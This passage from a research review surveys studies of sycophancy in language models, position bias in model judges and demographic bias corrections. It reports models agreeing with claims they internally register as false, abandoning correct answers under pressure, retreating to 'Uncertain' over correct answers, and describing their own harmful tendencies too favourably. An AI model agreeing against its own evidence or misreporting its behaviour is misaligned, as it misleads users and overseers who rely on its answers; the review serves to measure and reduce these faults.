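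More plausible arguments may be even harder to resist. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems. The most damaging version by far included a plausible but incorrect justification written by a model, and every model tested lost some accuracy.

A model told to judge a user's claims on their merits still has to work out what those merits are. It can easily set aside a user's wish, which is not evidence for a claim, but it does much worse with a false argument, where it has to find the mistake. The small models therefore seem to show both kinds of sycophancy, and the instruction mainly reduces the kind explained by approval-seeking.

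### Agreeing with a claim the model represents as false

Some models agree with claims they can recognise as false, which further supports the approval-seeking explanation. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported an early example, in which Google's PaLM models endorsed a user's incorrect sums despite being able to identify them as wrong.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the same pattern in the attention heads of twelve open-weight models. These components carry information from one part of a text to another. Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and separately by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. The top heads on the two lists were mostly the same, with a median overlap of 67%.

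Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). The heads seem to help the model resist false claims, and Pandey concludes that a sycophantic model detects the error and agrees anyway. Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, is about a tenth as sycophantic, yet both models have the shared heads. The newer training seems to have changed how the model responds to an error more than whether it detects one.

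This gives some hope that instructions can work, because a model that already registers the error only needs to act on it. But it doesn't show that the model agrees in order to please the user. A model could register that "Sydney" conflicts with what it learned in training and still answer according to the prompt, as it should when the prompt contains newer or better information. To separate these explanations, one would have to check whether the same internal signal appears, and still fails to determine the answer, when the false claim comes from an atlas instead of the user.

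Shapira and colleagues found evidence for the other side in the weights of the two small models. They searched for weights that contributed to sycophantic answers, using only examples of users exerting pressure, and set 1,000 of the several billion weights to zero. Llama's rate of yielding to stated beliefs and doubts fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and its general abilities changed little. But it also responded less to reliable sources. When such a source gave the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, Llama shifted towards that answer less than half as much as before (2.86 instead of 6.14, in log-odds).

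They then repeated the search using only examples of credible sources. This search selected 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen, whereas a search based on recalling facts selected about 1%. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the two behaviours share some, but not all, of their weights.

The explanations are compatible. Rewarding models for agreement could have led them to give users' claims too much weight, and Shapira and colleagues present their view as a refinement of the approval-seeking account. A prompt instruction meant to reduce approval-seeking can also affect how the model uses evidence.

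### Correct answers that become "Uncertain"

A model can also stop agreeing with a mistaken user without giving the right answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real web searches. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The user stated a right or wrong belief, and some prompts told the model not to go along with the user's view unless it was true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

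| Model | Wrong belief | Wrong belief and instruction | Right belief | Right belief and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 51.7 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 56.1 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 54.8 | 51.6 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| Doubao, no reasoning | 42.1 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 63.0 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

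The instruction worked best on Qwen with reasoning. Qwen had been 14.9 points more accurate when the user was right than when the user was wrong, and the instruction reduced this difference to 1.1 points. Accuracy fell when the user was right, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that ignores unsupported opinions also loses the benefit of correct ones.

Doubao with reasoning did badly by comparison. The instruction lowered its accuracy whether the user was right or wrong, and it became no more independent of the user, since the difference in accuracy between the two cases went from 10.1 points to 11.0.

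In the results without reasoning, the instruction changed some correct answers to "Uncertain", an effect that a test counting only agreement with false beliefs would not detect. When the user was wrong, the instruction reduced Doubao's wrong answers from 21.6% to 12.3%, but "Uncertain" answers rose from 36.3% to 50.0% and correct ones fell. Of the answers that Doubao had got right despite the user's wrong belief, 20.9% became "Uncertain" once the instruction was added. For DeepSeek, the figure was 21.8%.

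The instruction not to accommodate the user may not have caused the change. The same prompt told the models to answer "Uncertain" if they lacked confidence or reliable information, and that rule alone could have made them more cautious. Liu and colleagues did not test the prompt without a stated belief, which would have helped to measure the prompt's general effect. Some of the lost answers may also have been lucky guesses, for which "Uncertain" is the more honest reply.

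### The same trade-off under training

Training against sycophancy can make a model reject correct suggestions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Three small models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users accepted only 27% to 47% of these suggestions. Without this training, but prompted to think step by step, the same models accepted 61% to 75%. However, that prompt did little to protect them from wrong suggestions and often made them more sycophantic.

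A third method, from Beigi and colleagues, did well on both tests. It rewarded models for reasoning steps that reduced their uncertainty about the right answer. The trained models accepted 65% to 80% of correct suggestions, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions containing a user's mistake rose from 11.5% to 50.3%. Instructions to review an answer, or to bear in mind that the question might contain incorrect information, changed accuracy by −7.9 to +3.6 points.

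Whether a model should accept these suggestions is debatable, because a user who says "I am not sure" has given it little reason to. Shapira and colleagues argue we should judge a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time, since the model can't know which suggestions will turn out to be correct. By that standard, Beigi and colleagues measured how readily models accept correct guesses more than how they respond to good evidence.

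Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a note with supporting evidence. They then trained models either on examples of resisting pressure or on a mixture that also included examples of accepting evidence. The table shows the resulting changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Ideally, the figure for yielding is negative and the figure for correction is positive.

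| Questions | Resistance only: yielding | Resistance only: correction | Mixture: yielding | Mixture: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact verification | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The trade-off between resistance and correction is common but not inevitable. Training on resistance alone sharply reduced correction on fact verification, by more than it reduced yielding, but it improved both behaviours on little-known facts. Training on the mixture improved both on three of the four sets, although it made the model yield more on maths. In the other three models, the two goals still conflicted on one to three of the four sets after training on the mixture.

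Ma and colleagues also report a result that counts against the approval-seeking explanation. Before any training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the evidence was presented as the user's own thought than when it appeared as a reference note. In Gemma-3-4B, the correction rate fell from 59.8% to 44.7%. If approval-seeking were the main cause, the models should have corrected themselves more often when the evidence came from the user.

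More selective training may reduce the conflict further. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate rewards for, among other things, resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in five models, and removing individual rewards suggested that each controlled a different aspect of behaviour. An instruction such as "be sceptical of the user" does not distinguish pressure from evidence in this way.

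### Room to reason before answering

Some of the trade-off may come from making models answer too quickly. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a free reply before giving a final answer, which Lee limited to either 96 or 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

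| Qwen3-4B | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Whether the challenge helps depends on how many right and wrong answers there are to change. If *a* is the original accuracy, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

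change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak.

The challenge raises accuracy when a < c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B, this threshold is about 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. Its original accuracy was 66%, so the challenge lowered accuracy with short replies and raised it with long ones. Counting only abandoned answers would have made the long replies look worse.

When models could not reason before answering, resisting pressure and accepting correction were closely linked. Lee found a steering vector that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee concludes that the tension between the two is partly an artefact of stopping models before they finish reasoning. The same artefact could affect the results of Shapira and colleagues, who told models to return only the letter of an option.

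However, Qwen3-4B had no chance to reason about the question before the long replies, because Lee read its original answer from the probabilities of the four letters. It might have corrected just as many answers if it had reasoned without being challenged. The challenge also contained no evidence, so the experiment can't show that longer replies help a model tell good evidence from bad. Qwen3-4B also abandoned more right answers with the long replies, so more reasoning did not make it better at resisting pressure.

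Lee also tried an instruction not to change an answer without a reason. This seems better designed than a warning about the user, because it still lets the model change its answer for a good reason, but it had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B. With the instruction, the model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without it, and corrected 14.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 13.4%. Replies in this test were limited to 96 tokens, so the instruction might help a model that can think longer about what counts as a reason.

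A more structured request has worked better. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and had the user lean one way or the other. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between how often the model says yes when the user leans towards yes and how often it says yes when the user leans towards no. A score of 0 means the user has no influence, and 0.3 means the model says yes about twice as often when the user leans towards yes.

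A plain instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the sycophancy scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not to zero, and raised the score of Llama 4 Scout. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest. An alternative prompt kept that instruction and also had the model work through five steps, including what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite and if it ignored the user. With ten worked examples added, the scores when the user sounded certain fell to 0.06 for Llama and 0.02 for Opus.

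Bhalla and Gligorić report that models still responded to genuine evidence under the procedure. Because it combines the plain instruction with reasoning, worked examples and the imagined opposite, we can't tell which additions made it effective. It also overcorrected in one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users who sounded certain, and with the procedure it tended to disagree even with users who sounded tentative.

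Users can also change how they state their opinion. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers, it was nearly 70 times as likely to pick one of them if a confident user told it to as it was if the user told it not to. When the user phrased the same suggestion as a question, the difference was only about 5%. Users can also leave their opinion out, which is a form of blinding.

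## Direction: position bias and not knowing which way one leans

Position bias is a model judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Blinding can keep a user's opinion out of a prompt, but it can't remove position bias from a single prompt, because a prompt that compares two answers has to put one of them first. A common alternative is to warn the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge that its evaluation "should not be influenced by the order" of the responses, alongside other remedies such as judging every pair in both orders.

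This warning makes the judge aware of a possible bias but leaves out its direction and size, the third of Wilson and Brekke's conditions. The judge can't work them out from the pair in front of it either, because it sees that pair in only one order. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this for a simple mathematical model of a judge. Let *L* be the log-odds that the judge picks answer A over answer B, which is positive when it tends to pick A. Suppose *L* combines *q*, how much better the judge finds A, with *b*, a bonus for whichever answer comes first. In slightly simplified notation:

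A first: L₁ = q + b

B first: L₂ = q − b

If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds that a judge picks answer A when A comes first and second, then its preference for A apart from position is q = (L₁ + L₂)/2 and its position bias is b = (L₁ − L₂)/2. Suppose the judge picks A 77% of the time when A comes first, so L₁ is 1.2. It may clearly prefer A and have no position bias, or it may rate the answers equally and favour the first one. If it picks A only 40% of the time when A comes second, L₂ is −0.4. Then q is 0.4 and b is 0.8, so most of the apparent preference for A came from its position. A judge making a single comparison has only L₁, so it can't separate q from b.

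### Consistency and lean

Researchers measure position bias in two ways. Consistency under swapping is the share of answer pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. The signed position score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, counting both orders, so a positive score means the judge leans towards the first answer.

Suppose three judges each compare ten pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties allowed:

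| Judge | Same answer both times | First position both times | Second position both times | Consistency | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 pairs | 4 pairs | 0 pairs | 60% | +0.4 |
| Q | 6 pairs | 0 pairs | 4 pairs | 60% | −0.4 |
| R | 6 pairs | 2 pairs | 2 pairs | 60% | 0 |

On each of the six consistent pairs, each judge picks the first position once and the second once, so these verdicts cancel out. P picks the first position 14 times out of 20 and the second six times, which gives (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. Q's counts are reversed, which gives −0.4.

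A warning to give the second answer more credit might make P consistent on some of its four remaining pairs. It can't help Q, which already picks the second answer on all four of its remaining pairs and might start doing so on a fifth. R needs to give more credit to the second answer on two pairs and to the first on two others, so no single direction is right for all four.

Real judges differ in the same way. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured both quantities for 12 judges that compared chatbot answers in seven languages. These are five of them:

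| Judge | Position score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B are about equally consistent, but only GPT-4o-mini clearly favors one position. It picked the first position both times on 22.1% of comparisons and the second both times on 6.7%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 4.9% and 5.7%. Many of Qwen3-32B's other changes were between a preference and a tie, which the judges could also declare. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer.

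The lean can also reverse within one model. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare news summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs. It picked the summary in second position in both orders for 273 of them, and the one in first position in both orders for 27. Yet it leaned towards the first answer in the multilingual comparisons, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it picked the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. The prompts and the tasks both differed, so we can't tell which reversed the lean. Either way, someone who measures a judge's lean on one task could write a warning against the wrong position for the next.

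### A warning about the first answer

Yin and colleagues included position bias among the seven biases for which they compared warnings with critiques. Their three judges compared 500 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and had to choose one answer each time. The table shows consistency:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
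| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

The warning made gpt-oss and Gemma more consistent and Claude less consistent. Claude's drop was nine pairs. None of the three changes is statistically significant if we treat the runs as independent samples, although a test that matched the verdicts pair by pair might find a significant change.

This warning did give a direction. Yin and colleagues defined position bias as favouring "whichever output appears first", and told judges to reconsider whether the second answer might be better if they found themselves leaning towards the first by default. All three judges received the same direction, whichever way they leaned. Claude Opus 4.6 may lean towards the second answer, as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the news summaries. Of the 908 pairs where order mattered, Haiku picked the second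 position in both orders on 794 and the first position in both orders on one. If Opus has a similar lean, the warning would have pushed it further the wrong way, as the flexible correction model predicts for people who are wrong about the direction of their bias.

That explanation is a guess, because Yin and colleagues report consistency but not the direction of the bias. Their standard prompt for comparing two answers puts factual correctness first, while the prompt with the position warning puts following the instruction first. This difference could change consistency even if the warning had no effect on position bias.

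Self-critique raised consistency for Claude and Gemma but lowered it for gpt-oss. This was the only one of the 21 combinations of judge and bias in which self-critique didn't help. In a separate run, Claude was 92.6% consistent after a critique that named position bias and 93.2% consistent after one that asked about "any systematic bias". So Claude's improvement probably came from looking again rather than from knowing which bias to look for. The external critic made all three judges less consistent, even though its training had covered position bias.

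An older experiment also found no benefit from a warning. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options in multiple-choice questions were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. With this instruction, the model's accuracy varied more with the letter of the correct option. The standard deviation across letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points on one set of questions and from 3.3 to 3.9 on another.

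The instruction may have told the model to disregard the wrong influence. Zheng and colleagues found that shuffling the letters so that they no longer matched the order of the options hardly changed the variation, while removing the letters reduced it to 1.0 and 0.6. The model seems to have been responding mainly to the letters, so telling it to disregard the order would not have addressed most of the bias. The preferred letter also differed between models. With the correct answers spread evenly over four letters, gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often and llama-30B chose A.

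### Almost no bias on identical answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias and concluded that position bias is now negligible. Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each compared 50 pairs of identical answers and could declare a tie. Every judge's position score was within 0.04 of zero. This seems hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' finding that their judges changed their choice on 13% to 20% of pairs when the order changed.

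Both findings can be true because position could affect the two tests differently. A judge that sees the same text twice can call it a tie. Yin and colleagues' judges compared different answers and could not call a tie, so when a judge found two answers equally good, the order could determine its choice. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

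The measures also differ. Without ties, let *u* be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first position both times and *v* the share on which it picks the second position both times. Then

consistency = 1 − u − v, and position score = u − v.

Claude Opus 4.6's consistency of 87.4% means that u + v = 0.126. Its position score could therefore be anywhere from −0.126 to +0.126, including zero.

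Soumik's results show both patterns. Soumik had each judge compare 400 pairs of real chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14 to 67 for Llama-3.3-70B. At least a tenth of these judges' verdicts therefore depended on the order, even though the judges showed almost no bias on identical answers. Soumik calls this position sensitivity, to distinguish it from a lean in one direction.

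A low position score is thus weak evidence that order doesn't matter. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the first answer was within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away. Gemini is almost perfectly neutral by that measure, yet it changed about 13% of its verdicts in the multilingual comparisons when the answers were swapped.

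Reasoning may reduce position bias itself. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that reason at length showed almost no position bias on multiple-choice questions and on questions about several documents. Asking a model to think step by step also reduced the bias. But Yin and colleagues ran their judges with default reasoning and still found many inconsistent verdicts, perhaps because choosing the better of two chatbot answers is more subjective than choosing a correct option.

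### Asking a model which way it leans

If a model could report which way it leans, a user could put its answer in the warning. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They covered nine behaviours, including sycophancy and demographic bias but not position bias. They prompted models to predict how often each behaviour would occur in different situations, such as how often the model would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each academic subject, and then measured the actual rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

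| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in other situations, a separate model with the same record predicted their behaviour better than they did (0.28, compared with 0.19). The largest models did not do detectably better than small ones, although the uncertainty was too great to rule out a modest improvement.

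Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies. Such a theory could mislead a model about its position bias. A model trained on text saying that judges favour the first answer may report that bias in itself even if it favours the second. Models also described themselves too favourably. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, their estimates of their own rates were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic agent.

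However, models can sometimes describe in numbers what drives their choices. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned models to give particular weights to different attributes when making a choice, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Further training improved their reports, including reports about decisions that the fine-tuning had not taught. But a weight deliberately instilled by training may be easier to report than an unintended bias that changes with the task. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so its new self-description partly fitted how it had behaved before the training.

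Earlier results are mixed too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one test in which models predicted which of two equally applicable rules they would follow only marginally better than chance. In another, models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that such an advantage could come from differences between the models rather than introspection.

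A model might not need to describe its bias if it could work out how it would have answered without the cue. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to do this in decisions about people of different races and genders. The request moved the models' answers further from the answers they gave when race and gender were actually hidden, and in some cases it reversed the bias.

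### Swapping the order and subtracting the lean

A researcher can correct for position bias without the judge knowing anything about it. If she has the judge's probabilities, she can run each pair in both orders and average:

P(A) = ½ [P(A when A is first) + P(A when B is first)]

The judge picked A 77% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, which averages to 58.5%. Averaging the two doesn't require knowing which position the judge favors, because any advantage from position helps A in one order and B in the other. With *n* options, Zheng and colleagues rotate them so that each appears once in every position, which takes *n* runs instead of one for every possible order.

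If she has only verdicts and they disagree, the usual choice is to record a tie. On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a harder benchmark, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%, because one answer in each pair is always better and a tie is therefore wrong. Soumik advises against swapping with this rule when every pair has a clear winner.

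The other approach is to measure the lean once and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, did this for questions with fixed responses, such as "Yes" and "No" or the letters A to D. They ran the model on about 100 calibration questions on which each response was correct equally often, and averaged the logarithm of the probability it gave to each response. For a new question *x*, the corrected score of response *r* is

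score(r) = log P(r | x) − average of log P(r | xₖ) over the calibration questions xₖ

and the response with the highest score becomes the answer. Because the calibration questions are balanced, a response that gets a higher average than the others is one the model favours regardless of the question. The same arithmetic would work for a judge choosing between "first" and "second".

The correction helped more when the model was more biased. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. On multiple-choice exam questions, where the model was less biased to begin with, accuracy barely changed. On the social science questions, the correction made the distribution of answers slightly more uneven.

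Swapping and subtracting don't repair the same fault. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that when every option appears equally often in every position, a common measure of bias is the product of two quantities:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order, and the positional skew is how unevenly its answers to those questions fall across the positions. Judges P and R have the same flip rate, but only P has any skew. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips. Subtracting a measured lean reduced the skew but removed almost no flips. Combining the orders removed some flips by settling on the same wrong answer each time, so more consistent answers weren't always more accurate.

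Ok and colleagues also tested a correction in the wrong direction. They assigned each model's measured lean to the wrong letters, and dividing it out increased the skew. An outside correction can therefore worsen the bias, as a mistaken warning can, but the person applying it can check the measurement first.

### Offsets that work in only one setting

Bhatt and Ivanova then tested whether an offset measured in one setting works in another. They changed the model, the question set or the prompt while keeping the other two the same. They counted a transfer as successful if the original offset achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of an offset measured in the new setting.

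| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 912 | 21.9% |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% |

The 80% threshold is strict, especially where even the right offset reduced the bias only a little. But on average, too, an offset borrowed from another model or another prompt left the answers slightly more biased than no correction did, even though Bhatt and Ivanova borrowed only from models in the same family.

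Zheng and colleagues had better results when they measured a model's preference for certain letters on one subject and applied that measurement to the same model on another subject. Their transfers kept the four-option format, whereas some of Bhatt and Ivanova's were between tasks as different as arithmetic and reading comprehension. A measured offset may therefore still apply to a new subject if the format and prompt stay the same.

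Sometimes one offset isn't enough even within a single setting. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that label the emotion in a recording and receive their own previous label as context. When the previous label was wrong, one model adopted it between 4.76% and 98.20% of the time, depending on the label. Seven of the ten prompts they tried told the model to ignore the previous label, but under every prompt it adopted the wrong label at least 59.7% of the time on average. Their fallback correction uses a separate set of offsets for each previous label.

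These results make it unlikely that a model could use general knowledge to work out a useful correction for its own position bias. It would need a measurement of its own bias on the same task with the same prompt, and what it has read about other judges is a poor substitute. Adding that measurement to the prompt may also change the bias. A researcher who measures a position score of −0.3 and includes it in the warning would therefore have to measure again with the warning in place.

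It is also unclear how a judge would use a correct figure for its bias. The researcher can subtract a bias of 0.8 from a log-odds of 1.2 and see that the judge still prefers A, but the judge has to write "first" or "second" without seeing either number. The judge could estimate its bias more directly if it received each pair in both orders in separate runs, but then the researcher could average the two results herself and would not need to warn the judge.

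## Size: demographic bias and corrections that overshoot

A judge that can't tell which position it favours may correct in the wrong direction. With race and gender, a model can make a plausible guess at the direction of its bias, because its training text contains many accounts of discrimination against Black people and women. But an instruction not to discriminate rarely gives the size of the bias, so the model may correct in the right direction but by too much.

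### An instruction that reversed the gap

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) had Anthropic's models advise a law professor on whether to admit a student to a popular class. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, entrance-exam score and undergraduate grades, taken from a survey of law students. The researchers ran each profile twice, once with the student described as Black and once as white, and measured how much the probability of a "yes" changed.

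One version of the prompt contained no instruction about bias. A second said that the professor wanted decisions "in no way biased against students based on their race or gender", and asked for fair recommendations that did not depend on either. In a third, the model also wrote out how to answer "in a way that is fair and avoids discrimination of any kind" before deciding.

The effect depended on the model's size and how much feedback training it had received (training on people's ratings of its answers). The table gives approximate gaps in percentage points. A negative figure means the model was less likely to admit the Black student.

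| Model | Feedback training | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | 800 steps | −15 | +5 |
| 175 billion | 50 steps | −15 | −15 |
| 175 billion, reasoning first | 50 steps | −15 | −5 |
| 175 billion, reasoning first | 800 steps | −3 | +7 |

The instruction moved the 52-billion-parameter model by about 20 points, when 15 would have closed the gap. With reasoning, it moved the largest model by 10 points both after 50 steps, when the gap was 15 points, and after 800 steps, when the gap was three, so the size of the correction didn't match the size of the bias. Without reasoning, the instruction had no effect on the largest model after 50 steps, closed the gap after about 600 and produced a 10-point preference for Black students after 1,000. Models with fewer than 52 billion parameters had almost no gap, with or without the plain instruction.

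Because every profile in the experiment indicated the student's race, we can't tell whether the instruction made the models more generous to Black students, harsher to white ones, or both.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models can correct themselves in this way once they reach about 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues, based partly on models' internal states, that the ability is not innate.

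### A model that already favoured disadvantaged groups

The direction of a demographic bias can also differ from what a model or its user would guess. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) put 9,450 questions to Claude 2.0 about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. Within each kind, the questions differed only in the person's age, race and gender, and "yes" was always the better outcome for that person.

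With no instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial preferences were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Compensating for an assumed prejudice against Black applicants would make this bias worse. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that training examples meant to counter racism and sexism may have had too broad an effect, which would make the bias itself an overcorrection.

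"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" measured bias as the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" between a given person and a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. The paper then tested adding various sentences to the prompt, including a statement that the user didn't support affirmative action and a request that demographics have no influence, with the word "really" repeated up to four times.

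Two longer instructions gave the best results. One prohibited discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups, and said that either would cause legal trouble. The other said that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked for "the decision that you would make if shown such a redacted profile". Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. That average covers seven attributes, including age, where the bias was in the opposite direction, so the effects on particular groups may be larger.

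Both instructions describe where the correction should stop, which may be why they worked without a large reversal. Another prompt told Claude that its biases tended to favour groups that had suffered discrimination, and had it reason before answering. This prompt gave the direction of the bias but wasn't among the three instructions that Tamkin and colleagues identified as most effective. The prompts also differed in length and in their legal threats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

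To check for side effects, the researchers correlated Claude's decisions before and after adding each instruction. The correlation was about 0.92 for the two best instructions, so Claude still ranked the cases in much the same way. But a correlation doesn't change if every decision becomes less favourable by the same amount, so an instruction that made Claude stricter with everyone could pass this test.

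### Company details in a hiring prompt

The same kind of instruction did much worse in a more realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. In the bare test, the prompt contained little besides the résumé and an instruction against bias. The realistic version added the employer's name (Meta), the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

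They tried four instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another was Tamkin and colleagues' warning against bias in either direction. A third was to check the assessment for hidden assumptions. The last was a long statement that favouring any group, even with good intentions, replaces one bias with another. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended an interview for the Black candidate. The bare-test column averages results over the four instructions.

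| Model | Bare test | Meta: legal reminder | Meta: both directions | Meta: hidden assumptions | Meta: long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |

No instruction worked best for every model, and the long statement worked best for none, although it warned against exactly this kind of preference. Two other Gemma models had gaps of at most 4.5 points, and the models generally favoured women over men by smaller margins. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

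The bare test may have hidden some of the bias because the models accepted nearly everyone in it. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates in the bare test but only 40% with the Meta details, which left many more close calls that race could affect. High acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation. With the Meta details and the instruction about hidden assumptions, Claude accepted 78% of white candidates and 86% of Black ones. It accepted a similar share of candidates in the bare test with the legal reminder, but the racial gap there was only half a percentage point.

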